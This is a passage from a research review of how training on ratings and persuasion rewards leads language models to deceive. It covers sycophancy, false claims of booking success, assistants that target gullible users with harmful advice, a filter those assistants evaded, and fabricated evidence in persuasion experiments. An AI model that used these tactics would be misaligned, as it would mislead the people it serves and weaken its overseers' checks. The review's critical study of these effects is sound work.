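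Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, and in the original experiment it fell by less than two points, which could easily be random variation. If it had stayed level, the run would not have counted as reward hacking, yet people would have been just as badly misled. This may have happened in the middle run, where accuracy stayed close to random guessing while reward grew, but nobody asked people whether its wrong answers had become more convincing.

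The same gap affects the repaired run. Chandna and colleagues, working with a small academic budget, repeated one of the three setups and did no human study. Accuracy can rise while the remaining errors become more persuasive. If the repaired model's false approval rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original, the share of all its answers that were both wrong and approved would still have fallen from about 24% to 20%, because there would be far fewer wrong answers. In the original experiment, where accuracy stayed near 50%, the same calculation gives a rise from about 22% to 35%. The repaired run is therefore good news for users overall, but it doesn't show whether training made individual errors harder to spot.

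### Persuasion when correctness is out of reach

Judges who had the passage and were paid to be accurate approved more arguments for the same wrong answers, and nothing in the critique suggests that this result was mismeasured. The critique does change the explanation for it. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, but much better evidence about what happens when a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognize it.

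The odds formula for ideal training predicts the same thing. If right and wrong answers earn the same average reward, training shouldn't favor the right ones, but it can still favor the arguments that score highest. With the full story available, the model can learn to answer correctly, and the repaired run suggests that it then becomes a good deal more accurate. The control trained on true answers complicates this slightly, because its accuracy also rose. If it used the same shortened stories, most of its questions were supposedly unanswerable, so the model must have found clues in the wording of the options or in the minority of stories that still contained the answer.

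A model that argues convincingly for a wrong answer may not know that it is wrong. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had identified a deliberately sabotaged model's faulty programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF-trained model. They take this as a warning that methods tested on deliberate deception may miss the accidental kind. The model could also have guessed an answer and argued for it well, which would be closer to what Frankfurt calls bullshit than to lying, and would mean it had no hidden knowledge of the truth for the probe to detect.

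How often ordinary training meets these conditions is an open question. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for feedback can reward models for misleading people, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions, which differ from paid raters' judgments. Judges without an answer key are also common. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines what models learn when language-model judges grade factual answers without one. At the default threshold for accepting an answer, the models learned 7 to 19 wrong answers that the judge rewarded for every 100 training questions.

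Those were short factual claims with no supporting argument, so the models had learned what the judge would believe rather than how to persuade it. A much stricter threshold reduced the number to about one, but the models then withheld between 20 and 44 correct answers per 100 new questions. A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right can avoid rewarding wrong answers by rejecting more answers overall, and the model then learns to answer fewer questions.

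## Experiments that change when feedback is given or who gives it

Counting a model's rhetorical tactics before and after training can't separate the effect of ratings from the other effects of training, such as longer answers. A stronger test is to train two copies of the same model by the same method on the same kind of conversations, and change only the feedback. Both copies will show the side effects that any training would have, so a clear difference between them must come from the feedback.

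A tactic may still become more common only because one group of raters likes long answers, but even then the raters' preferences caused the change.

### Rating before or after the outcome

*RLHS* varies the timing of feedback from simulated customers. Some rate the shop assistant right after the conversation, and others rate it after learning how the purchase turned out. These are the assistants whose tactics Liang and colleagues counted.

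A customer who rates at once has to guess what the purchase will be worth. The guess is an average over the possible facts:

$$\text{value} = \sum_{s} P(s) \times U(s)$$

Here s is a possible state of affairs, such as "this television has 8K resolution", U(s) is what the customer gains from the purchase if s is true, and P(s) is the probability of s. The foresight value uses the customer's own beliefs at the end of the conversation as the probabilities. The hindsight value takes them from a simulation of the world that doesn't depend on what the assistant said.

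Suppose the television is worth 1 to the customer with 8K resolution and −1 without it, and the true chance that it has 8K is 30%. A customer who believes the chance is 60% expects a value of 0.2. If the assistant persuades the customer that the chance is 90%, the foresight value rises to 0.8, but the hindsight value stays at −0.4. The assistant can improve the hindsight value only by getting the customer to buy something else, or nothing.

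The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work, because the assistant can't influence the simulation's errors by talking to the customer. When the team replaced the large simulator with Llama 2 7B, the same small model they were training, average true utility after PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

In the main hindsight condition, the customer learns whether the chosen product has the required feature and then compares the two stores. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with ratings converted to the 1-to-5 scale.

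| Method and feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate | 4.9 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 3.7 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate | 4.9 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 3.8 | 0.18 |

The negative scores mean that customers of the assistants trained on immediate feedback would have done better to buy nothing. A score of 0.18 is modest, but even a perfect assistant couldn't average 1, because some scenarios contain no suitable product. If features are present, absent and unspecified equally often, about 30% of scenarios contain no suitable product, and the best possible average is about 0.7.

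The two kinds of feedback also had different effects outside the shop. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognizes made-up information, Llama 3 8B scored 0.57 before the shop training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.58 after training on hindsight feedback. On TrustLLM's sycophancy test, where lower is better, the copy trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700 and the copy trained on hindsight feedback scored 0.667. The differences between the two copies are small, but shop training in general can't explain them because both copies went through it.

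This experiment changed what the customer knew more than it changed the time of the rating. The two raters in the bicycle example differed in a similar way.

### Two hundred shoppers

The team also tested the assistants with 200 people, each of whom shopped in one of ten scenarios. Half used a copy of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half used a copy trained with DPO on hindsight. Participants chose what to ask and read answers that the models had written in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The study counted a return as regret.

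| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. Among people who used the immediate-feedback copy, that rating had no detectable relation to how well they had done.

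The reported p-values are extremely small, but they assume that participants are independent, and the answers participants read came from only ten scenarios. The hindsight copy did better fairly consistently across scenarios, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

*RLHS* did not count tactics, so it can't show whether hindsight made paltering or weasel words rarer. One of its examples suggests that an assistant can still mislead after hindsight training. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, at $950 and $770, and the notes on a third, at $584, don't include this detail. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claims that the $584 dishwasher has them. The one trained on hindsight recommends the $950 dishwasher as the only one that meets the requirement, although the $770 one also does.

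*RLHS* describes this as withholding information, though the word "only" also makes it a false claim. The customer buys the $950 dishwasher, finds that the racks are adjustable, and has no reason to complain about the $180 they could have saved. Feedback after the outcome discourages only the deceptions that the outcome exposes. *RLHS* also tests giving the simulated customer complete information, which would expose this deception, but real customers rarely have complete information.

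### Users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) varied who gives the feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, and trained it further on ratings from simulated users, most of them played by the same model. In each round, the users scored conversations from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The model learned from both through Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that uses single answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs.

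| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking a trip or table | Not hearing that the booking system had failed | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Taking the risk and enjoying it | To omit the dangers and nudge the user toward the action |
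| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Several of these are familiar tactics in a more dangerous setting. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wonders about selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained assistant calls the plan "clever" and uses persuasive framing, presenting the theft as borrowing against future winnings.

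The starting model behaved acceptably except in some advice on risky actions and in its answers to political questions, where it was already sycophantic. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user was susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful answers. In the therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues then added users who would not reward them. The assistant saw a short profile of each user, and the susceptible ones had traits such as being gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else proper advice. This is a controlled comparison of how a single model behaves with different raters.

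The odds formula for ideal training helps explain why 2% was enough. Ideal training adjusts the answers to each prompt separately, and the user's profile is part of the prompt, so the share of susceptible users doesn't affect the final result. Real training could overlook a rare group, but selecting the conversations with the most extreme scores makes that less likely. If susceptible users give the highest scores, their 2% of conversations can make up almost a third of the top sixteenth.

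A count over all users would hardly reveal this. With 2% susceptible users, a tactic that the assistant used in every answer to them and in no others would appear in only 2% of answers. Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either, since the model's scores after training with this share of susceptible users were about the same as before.

The assistant could also learn to target users by a cue unrelated to gullibility. In another version, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, and the assistant learned to give harmful advice to users who liked red. When the profiles and opening messages didn't differ, it had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

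### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the assistant's training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to discourage users from making the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter model had the failed booking in its input and instructions to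 treat hiding errors as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

In the therapy-like and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations but missed borderline ones, and the assistant still became harmful by learning from those.

These experiments show what can happen but not how often it does, because the booking system always failed, risky actions led to good experiences, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made users susceptible. They argue that the 2% result makes this less of a problem, since only a few real users would need to be susceptible. This is reasonable for the therapy-like setting, but they did not test such small shares of susceptible users in the other three.

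### Users and paid raters

Paid raters usually follow written guidelines and judge answers to questions that don't affect their own lives. Users judge answers to their own questions by their own standards, if they give feedback at all. As the Chatbot Arena votes suggested, people who rate answers to their own messages may also be more tolerant of answers that agree with them.

Williams and colleagues also point out that a model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only the tactics that work on raters on average. But it may have a lot of information about a user from earlier messages or a memory feature, so it can learn which tactics work on which people. Paid raters who chat with the model themselves are an exception, since their messages reveal something about who they are.

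User feedback can also be better informed, because someone who rates a recipe after cooking and eating it knows more than a paid rater who has only read it. But a user who taps a heart before cooking knows no more than the rater, and may rate more generously.

Meta has tested training its chatbot, Meta AI, on "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can add to a message. About one in a thousand of the chatbot's answers receives one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three copies of a Llama 3 70B assistant. The copies had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on paid annotators' judgments, and differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the copies, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

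| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 10,000 answers | 10.0 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Change in answer length | | +1% | −2% |

The heart-trained copies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. When a user thanked it, the ordinary copy wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a heart-trained copy hoped for a "blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". That fits the definition of empty rhetoric, though it does little harm in a farewell. Response length barely changed, so it can't explain these differences.

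The farewells arose because users often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Users were rewarding conversations that ended well, but the reward model learned to score goodbyes highly, so training pushed the assistants toward ending conversations. Both heart-trained copies asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?", and the one with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

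Han and colleagues did not count paltering or unsupported claims, but their heart model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, so training on hearts would have done little to discourage pleasant falsehoods. It is also unclear whether helpfulness fell because users preferred less helpful answers or because the extra reward weakened the pressure to be helpful.

### The GPT-4o update

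The same ambiguity affects the best-known case. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday, April 27, the company had judged the model's behavior unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them toward impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first statement, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

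The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which can favor agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI has the best access to the evidence, but it called the assessment early and published no measurements of how much any behavior had increased.

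The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspects that together they caused the sycophancy. Testing this for three changes would take eight versions of the model, one for every combination. If a version with only the thumbs reward became sycophantic, the cause could be that users had rewarded sycophancy or that the new reward had diluted the one restraining it. Developers could distinguish these explanations by replacing users' ratings with random ones of the same weight, which would dilute the other rewards just as much without favoring sycophancy.

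Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it followed the users' judgment. Choosing between versions of a model by their popularity also optimizes for approval, and it can favor a tactic that training never rewarded.

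### Measurements from later products

xAI released the chatbot Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and published some of the numbers that are missing from the GPT-4o case. *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that xAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's style, personality and helpfulness, with other AI models as judges. In blind comparisons on live traffic, the new model beat its predecessor 64.78% of the time.

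xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the model goes along with a user's wrong suggestion. The rate was 7% for Grok 4, but 19% for Grok 4.1 when it reasons before answering and 23% when it doesn't. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie, the rate of dishonest answers rose from 43% to 49% and 46%, respectively. These increases came despite training meant to make Grok 4.1 more honest and less sycophantic, which xAI says did reduce both problems. The new personality rewards are an obvious suspect, but xAI published no results for a copy trained without them.

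Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, uses what users do with the model's work as feedback. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that training on this feedback increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. An edit that stays in the code has had at least some use, so this feedback is closer to hindsight than a heart reaction is.

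The reward still couldn't penalize the model for code it hadn't written, so the model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. The share of answers with edits dropped sharply until the developers changed the reward. Clarifying questions can be honest hedging, but here the model used them to avoid being judged. At Meta, training on hearts made a different kind of question rarer. We can't tell much from either change about whether users needed the questions.

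*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" to a particular reward. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A later check found that answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

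That reward was for a playful style, not for users' approval. During training, creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward didn't apply. OpenAI also found many of these words in the example answers used for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Counting any tactic just before and after GPT-5.5's preference training would miss habits the model had already picked up from such examples.

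## Training models to win over an audience

A thumbs-up usually means that a user liked an answer, not that it changed their mind. In several recent experiments, researchers made persuasion the goal, so a message succeeded only if it won a sale or a vote, or changed a belief. This is an extreme form of approval training, because almost nothing else about the message counts. The models could all hold a conversation before the experiments began.

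### Sales, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, set up three contests in which a model wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. They told the model to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography (one is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*), who read two competing messages and chose one. The audience saw only the messages, so it had little chance of noticing an invented detail.

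El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both already trained as assistants, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages and learns to imitate the one that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages.

The table gives the results for text feedback on 1,024 new sources per task. Extra wins are percentage points above 50%, the score a model would get if it tied with its untrained version.

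| Task and model | Extra wins | Tactic | Before | After | Points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +0.4 | 1.40 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +0.3 | 1.14 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Populist wording | 26.69% | 29.87% | +3.2 | 1.12 |
| | | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +1.5 | 1.27 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Populist wording | 23.02% | 24.97% | +2.0 | 1.08 |
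| | | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +1.3 | 1.26 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +3.1 | 2.89 |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | +0.3 | 1.16 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −2.3 | 0.71 |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.37% | +0.4 | 1.40 |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise of 3.1 percentage points. Two of the three headline comparisons combine results from different models. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from the Llama model trained by rejection fine-tuning and the rise from the one trained with text feedback. For elections, the vote figure comes from Llama, and the disinformation and populism figures come from Qwen.

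Misleading tactics can't explain most of the increase in wins. After training, the win rate of Llama's sales pitches rose by 5.9 points, while the rate of misrepresentation rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, something else, such as livelier writing, would have to account for the other 5.6 points.

The audience's choices can't fully explain the largest rise, in Qwen's disinformation rate, either. A model that perfectly imitates the winner of two messages can at most double the frequency of a tactic, and only if the tactic is rare and always wins. Qwen's disinformation rate nearly tripled with text feedback and rose 2.4-fold with rejection fine-tuning. Chance may account for part of the excess, and so may the fine-tuning itself, which El and Zou didn't test with a control trained on randomly chosen messages.

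A repeat of the experiment used an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist wording and misrepresentation rose again. Disinformation in speeches did not rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly, although the models trained with text feedback won by larger margins than in the original experiment in all three tasks.

The repetition also suggests how noisy the baseline is. The untrained models had not learned from either audience, so their rates should have been the same both times. But Llama's rate of populist wording was 23.0% in one version and 20.9% in the other, and its rate of disinformation in posts was 7.8% and 5.9%. Most of the changes in the table are no larger than these differences.

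GPT-4o detected the tactics, and some of its questions fit their labels poorly. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source, even a true one, so the label is closer to "unsupported claim". Populist wording, a form of persuasive framing, meant phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". The misrepresentation question was whether a pitch recommends or excuses unfair or deceptive business conduct. Read literally, that doesn't cover inventing a silicone case, as one trained model did.

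El and Zou checked the detector by hand on ten positive and ten negative examples per tactic. They agreed with it on 18 of 20 examples for four of the tactics and 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. Ten negative examples per tactic are too few to show how much the detector misses. If 5% of the messages it marked negative contained the tactic, a sample of ten would include none of them 60% of the time.

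The gain in persuasion is better supported, at least for sales. When 38 people compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training on text feedback, they preferred the trained version in 56.2% of 925 choices, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did. But the choices covered only 49 pairs of descriptions, so they are weaker evidence than 925 independent choices would be.

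### A juror who can't see the evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning and found much larger changes. The model being trained plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. It receives a list of the evidence and is told to be honest about it. A larger model plays a juror who knows the evidence only through the prosecutor's arguments. The reward is the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three rounds, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

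The starting models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before training, the smaller one raised a skeptical juror's confidence from 10% to 59%. After 100 training steps, it raised the juror's confidence from 10% to 96%. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model also became more likely to misrepresent real evidence and to tell the juror outright what to believe.

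To see what the reward favored, Wei and colleagues labeled 8,800 sets of arguments by which of 42 persuasion strategies they used, then compared arguments about the same case. False information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with conviction, though logical argument was also associated with it. The reward gave the model no reason to avoid dishonest strategies that worked, but it did not favor dishonesty in general.

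The trained model also became worse at recognizing fabricated claims as false, so some of its inventions may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies. When the researchers trained it to recognize fabricated claims, it became almost perfect at this but still used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies as before. Subtracting reward for each such strategy cut their number by more than half, though the gain in persuasion was then only about a quarter.

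The same model acted as the juror and labeled the strategies. No people took part, so a human jury might respond differently. Rewarding persuasion can also have more benign effects. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a small Llama model trained against a simulated listener became more persuasive partly by giving more information and being better calibrated.

### Political conversations with real people

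In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured attitude change in 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 positions. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. At least a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

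The researchers instructed every model to persuade, including those without persuasion training, so the comparison measures what training adds. They tried two methods. One was supervised fine-tuning on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their first study. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This best-of-N sampling leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, so reinforcement learning on the same predictions might have produced different tactics.

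The table also includes two versions of GPT-4o that differ in OpenAI's own training. The researchers had not trained either one to persuade.

| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 405B), with and without the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| The same models, with and without fine-tuning | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
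| GPT-4o from March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Without the reward model, the Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points, so the reward model made them about a third more persuasive. For models already trained by companies such as OpenAI and xAI, it added an average of only 0.6 points to 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

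Of eight instructions, the most effective was to present facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply being as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values worked less well. Across the instructions, persuasion was closely related to the number of checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

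This explains less of the reward model's effect. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.3 points each would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. The rest must come from other features of the chosen replies, such as better arguments or more relevant facts.

Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate and roughly ten were wrong. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate and roughly two were wrong.

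The wrong claims probably didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its share of wrong claims rose by 2.5 points, but it did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, wrong claims had no detectable persuasive benefit beyond adding to the total number of claims. They may be what Soubki and colleagues call a hitchhiker trait, rising alongside the amount of information. A model that has to supply 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of facts it can state accurately.

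A version of GPT-4o with web search judged the accuracy of the messages. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. Those messages all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the judge scored messages from other models.

### Wrong facts and empty phrases

A conversation full of wrong facts is almost the opposite of empty rhetoric, because its claims are specific enough to check. Nobody can check "a fairer future for everyone", but anyone with time and a search engine can find out whether "Rents fell by 12% after the reform" is wrong. Checking becomes difficult when there are many such claims. Someone who is given 25 of them in nine minutes has about 20 seconds for each, including the time it takes to read the replies and write back.

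A count of empty rhetoric could therefore fall while a model misinforms people more. The share of conversations with at least one wrong claim would show the increase but understate it. In the average condition, models made 5.6 claims per conversation, and 16% were wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, they made 22.5, and 30% were wrong. If errors occur independently, the share of conversations with at least one rises from about 62% to nearly 100%, or 1.6-fold. The number of wrong claims per conversation rises from 0.9 to 6.8, more than sevenfold.

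The remedies differ too. An editor can delete an empty phrase without checking anything, whereas finding a wrong fact requires research.

### Imitation followed by preference training

Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model only to select replies. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on preferences and measured how each training stage affected people's attitudes. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they first fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, which ended the refusals.

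They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments from a dataset Anthropic published. Finally, they applied identity preference optimization, a variant of DPO, to pairs of arguments for the same claim. The preferred argument in each pair was the one that had changed readers' ratings more, so the preferences were based on measured persuasion rather than opinions about quality.

The experiment randomly assigned 835 people in the United States to five groups. Each person read texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and rated their agreement before and after each one. The models tailored their texts to the reader's profile, while the control group read neutral texts.

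| Source of the texts | Average attitude change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 | 0.153 |
| Model trained on conspiracy texts | 0.103 | 0.251 |
| Same model, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 | 0.257 |
| Same model, then trained on preferences | 0.185 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | 0.202 |

Imitating persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006). Preference training added 0.03 (p = 0.81), and GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text (p = 0.94).

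Preference training may still have an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. With about 175 people per group, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, so the true benefit could be almost as large as that of imitation. The pairs also came from the same dataset that the model had already imitated for ten rounds, which left little new to learn. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

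A follow-up regression in the same paper adds to the uncertainty. For a reader with typical initial views, it estimates that GPT-4 was about 0.13 ahead of the neutral text and that the preference-trained model was 0.12 behind the one trained only by imitation. Random assignment should keep these estimates close to the differences between the group averages, but those differences are almost zero in both cases. The study was not preregistered, and the averages are the simpler evidence.

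The benefit of imitation seems to conflict with the UK experiments, where fine-tuning on persuasive conversations hardly helped, but the comparison models were very different. The Llama models in the UK experiments could already argue a case when told to, while Dalmiere and colleagues' comparison model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website. Some of its later improvement may have come from learning to write an ordinary argument. Their experiment had no group that read texts by the original Llama, so the effect of the conspiracy training is unknown. They also measured attitudes but didn't count tactics, so it's unclear what made the later texts more convincing.

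### Raters who are asked for helpfulness

In ordinary preference training, raters choose the more helpful answer, and most questions, such as how to descale a kettle, give the model no side to argue. The increases in populist wording and in telling a juror what to believe are therefore poor evidence of how a general assistant will change.

The two kinds of reward overlap when a rater has to be convinced that an answer is correct, as in the experiments where judges approved wrong answers. The overlap may be small. Suppose that training on persuasion alone would multiply the odds of a tactic by ten, and that being convinced makes up a tenth of a helpfulness rating. If the tactic doesn't affect the rest of the rating, then under the formula for ideal training the odds rise by only about 26%. If raters also mark the tactic down when they notice it, the odds could fall.

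Dense factual claims seem more likely to carry over than coercion or slogans, because raters and reward models often favor longer, more detailed answers. The two versions of GPT-4o suggest that ordinary development can push in this direction, since the later one was both more persuasive and less accurate. But the comparison can't show that human ratings caused either change, because OpenAI could have changed many things between August 2024 and March 2025, and both versions had instructions to persuade during the experiment.

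None of these experiments tested whether a model trained to persuade also invents facts for someone who only wants information. Wei and colleagues found that their prosecutor model also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, but those were persuasion tasks too. A direct test would train one copy of a model to change raters' beliefs and another to be helpful, using the same raters, and then count the rhetorical tactics in each copy's answers to ordinary questions.

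## Comparing base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of open models

Nearly all the experiments so far began with a model that had already learned to act as an assistant, so some of its habits may come from earlier training. For a few open models, the developers have published a checkpoint from each stage. Anyone can give the same task to the base model, the fine-tuned model and the preference-trained model, and see at which stage a habit first becomes common. If a phrase is rare in the base model, common after fine-tuning and no more common after that, the preference stage didn't create it.

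Most researchers who compare checkpoints count features that a program can detect, such as headings, stock phrases, punctuation and grammar. None of the style studies below labels answers for paltering, and only one, on a Mandarin figure of speech, judges whether each use was accurate and needed. A rise in the other markers shows a change in style, but not whether answers became more misleading.

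### The trouble with prompting a base model

A base model may continue a request instead of answering it, so researchers often give it the opening of a text and give the assistant model an instruction. Any difference between their outputs may then come from the prompts rather than the training.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. In the study, four checkpoints of OLMo 32B continued short stories by human authors. The base model saw only the start of each story, while the later checkpoints also got an instruction to continue it. As a control, the researchers also tested the base model with the instruction.

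They then measured how much the writing style varied from story to story, with the variation among the human authors set to 1. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model scored 3.02 without the instruction and 0.70 with it, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.52. The instruction alone produces 93% of the drop from 3.02 to 0.52, all of which would be credited to fine-tuning if only those two scores were compared. On two other sets of stories, the instruction made almost no difference, so there is no standard correction for its effect.

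Differences in length also distort the comparison. The base model's continuations of the *New Yorker* stories averaged 6 sentences, the fine-tuned model's 31 and the human writers' 55. An average over six sentences is noisy, which makes stories look more different from one another than they are. The base model's variation was 6.0 times the human level in the main analysis, but 2.5 times when Li and colleagues recalculated it as if every continuation had eight sentences. This control measured style on a different scale from the main analysis.

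Sampling settings seem to matter less. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested 16 models and found no systematic effect of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words. But GPT-3.5, when used to continue text instead of chatting, matched human style very well at a temperature of 1 and ranked second to last at 0.

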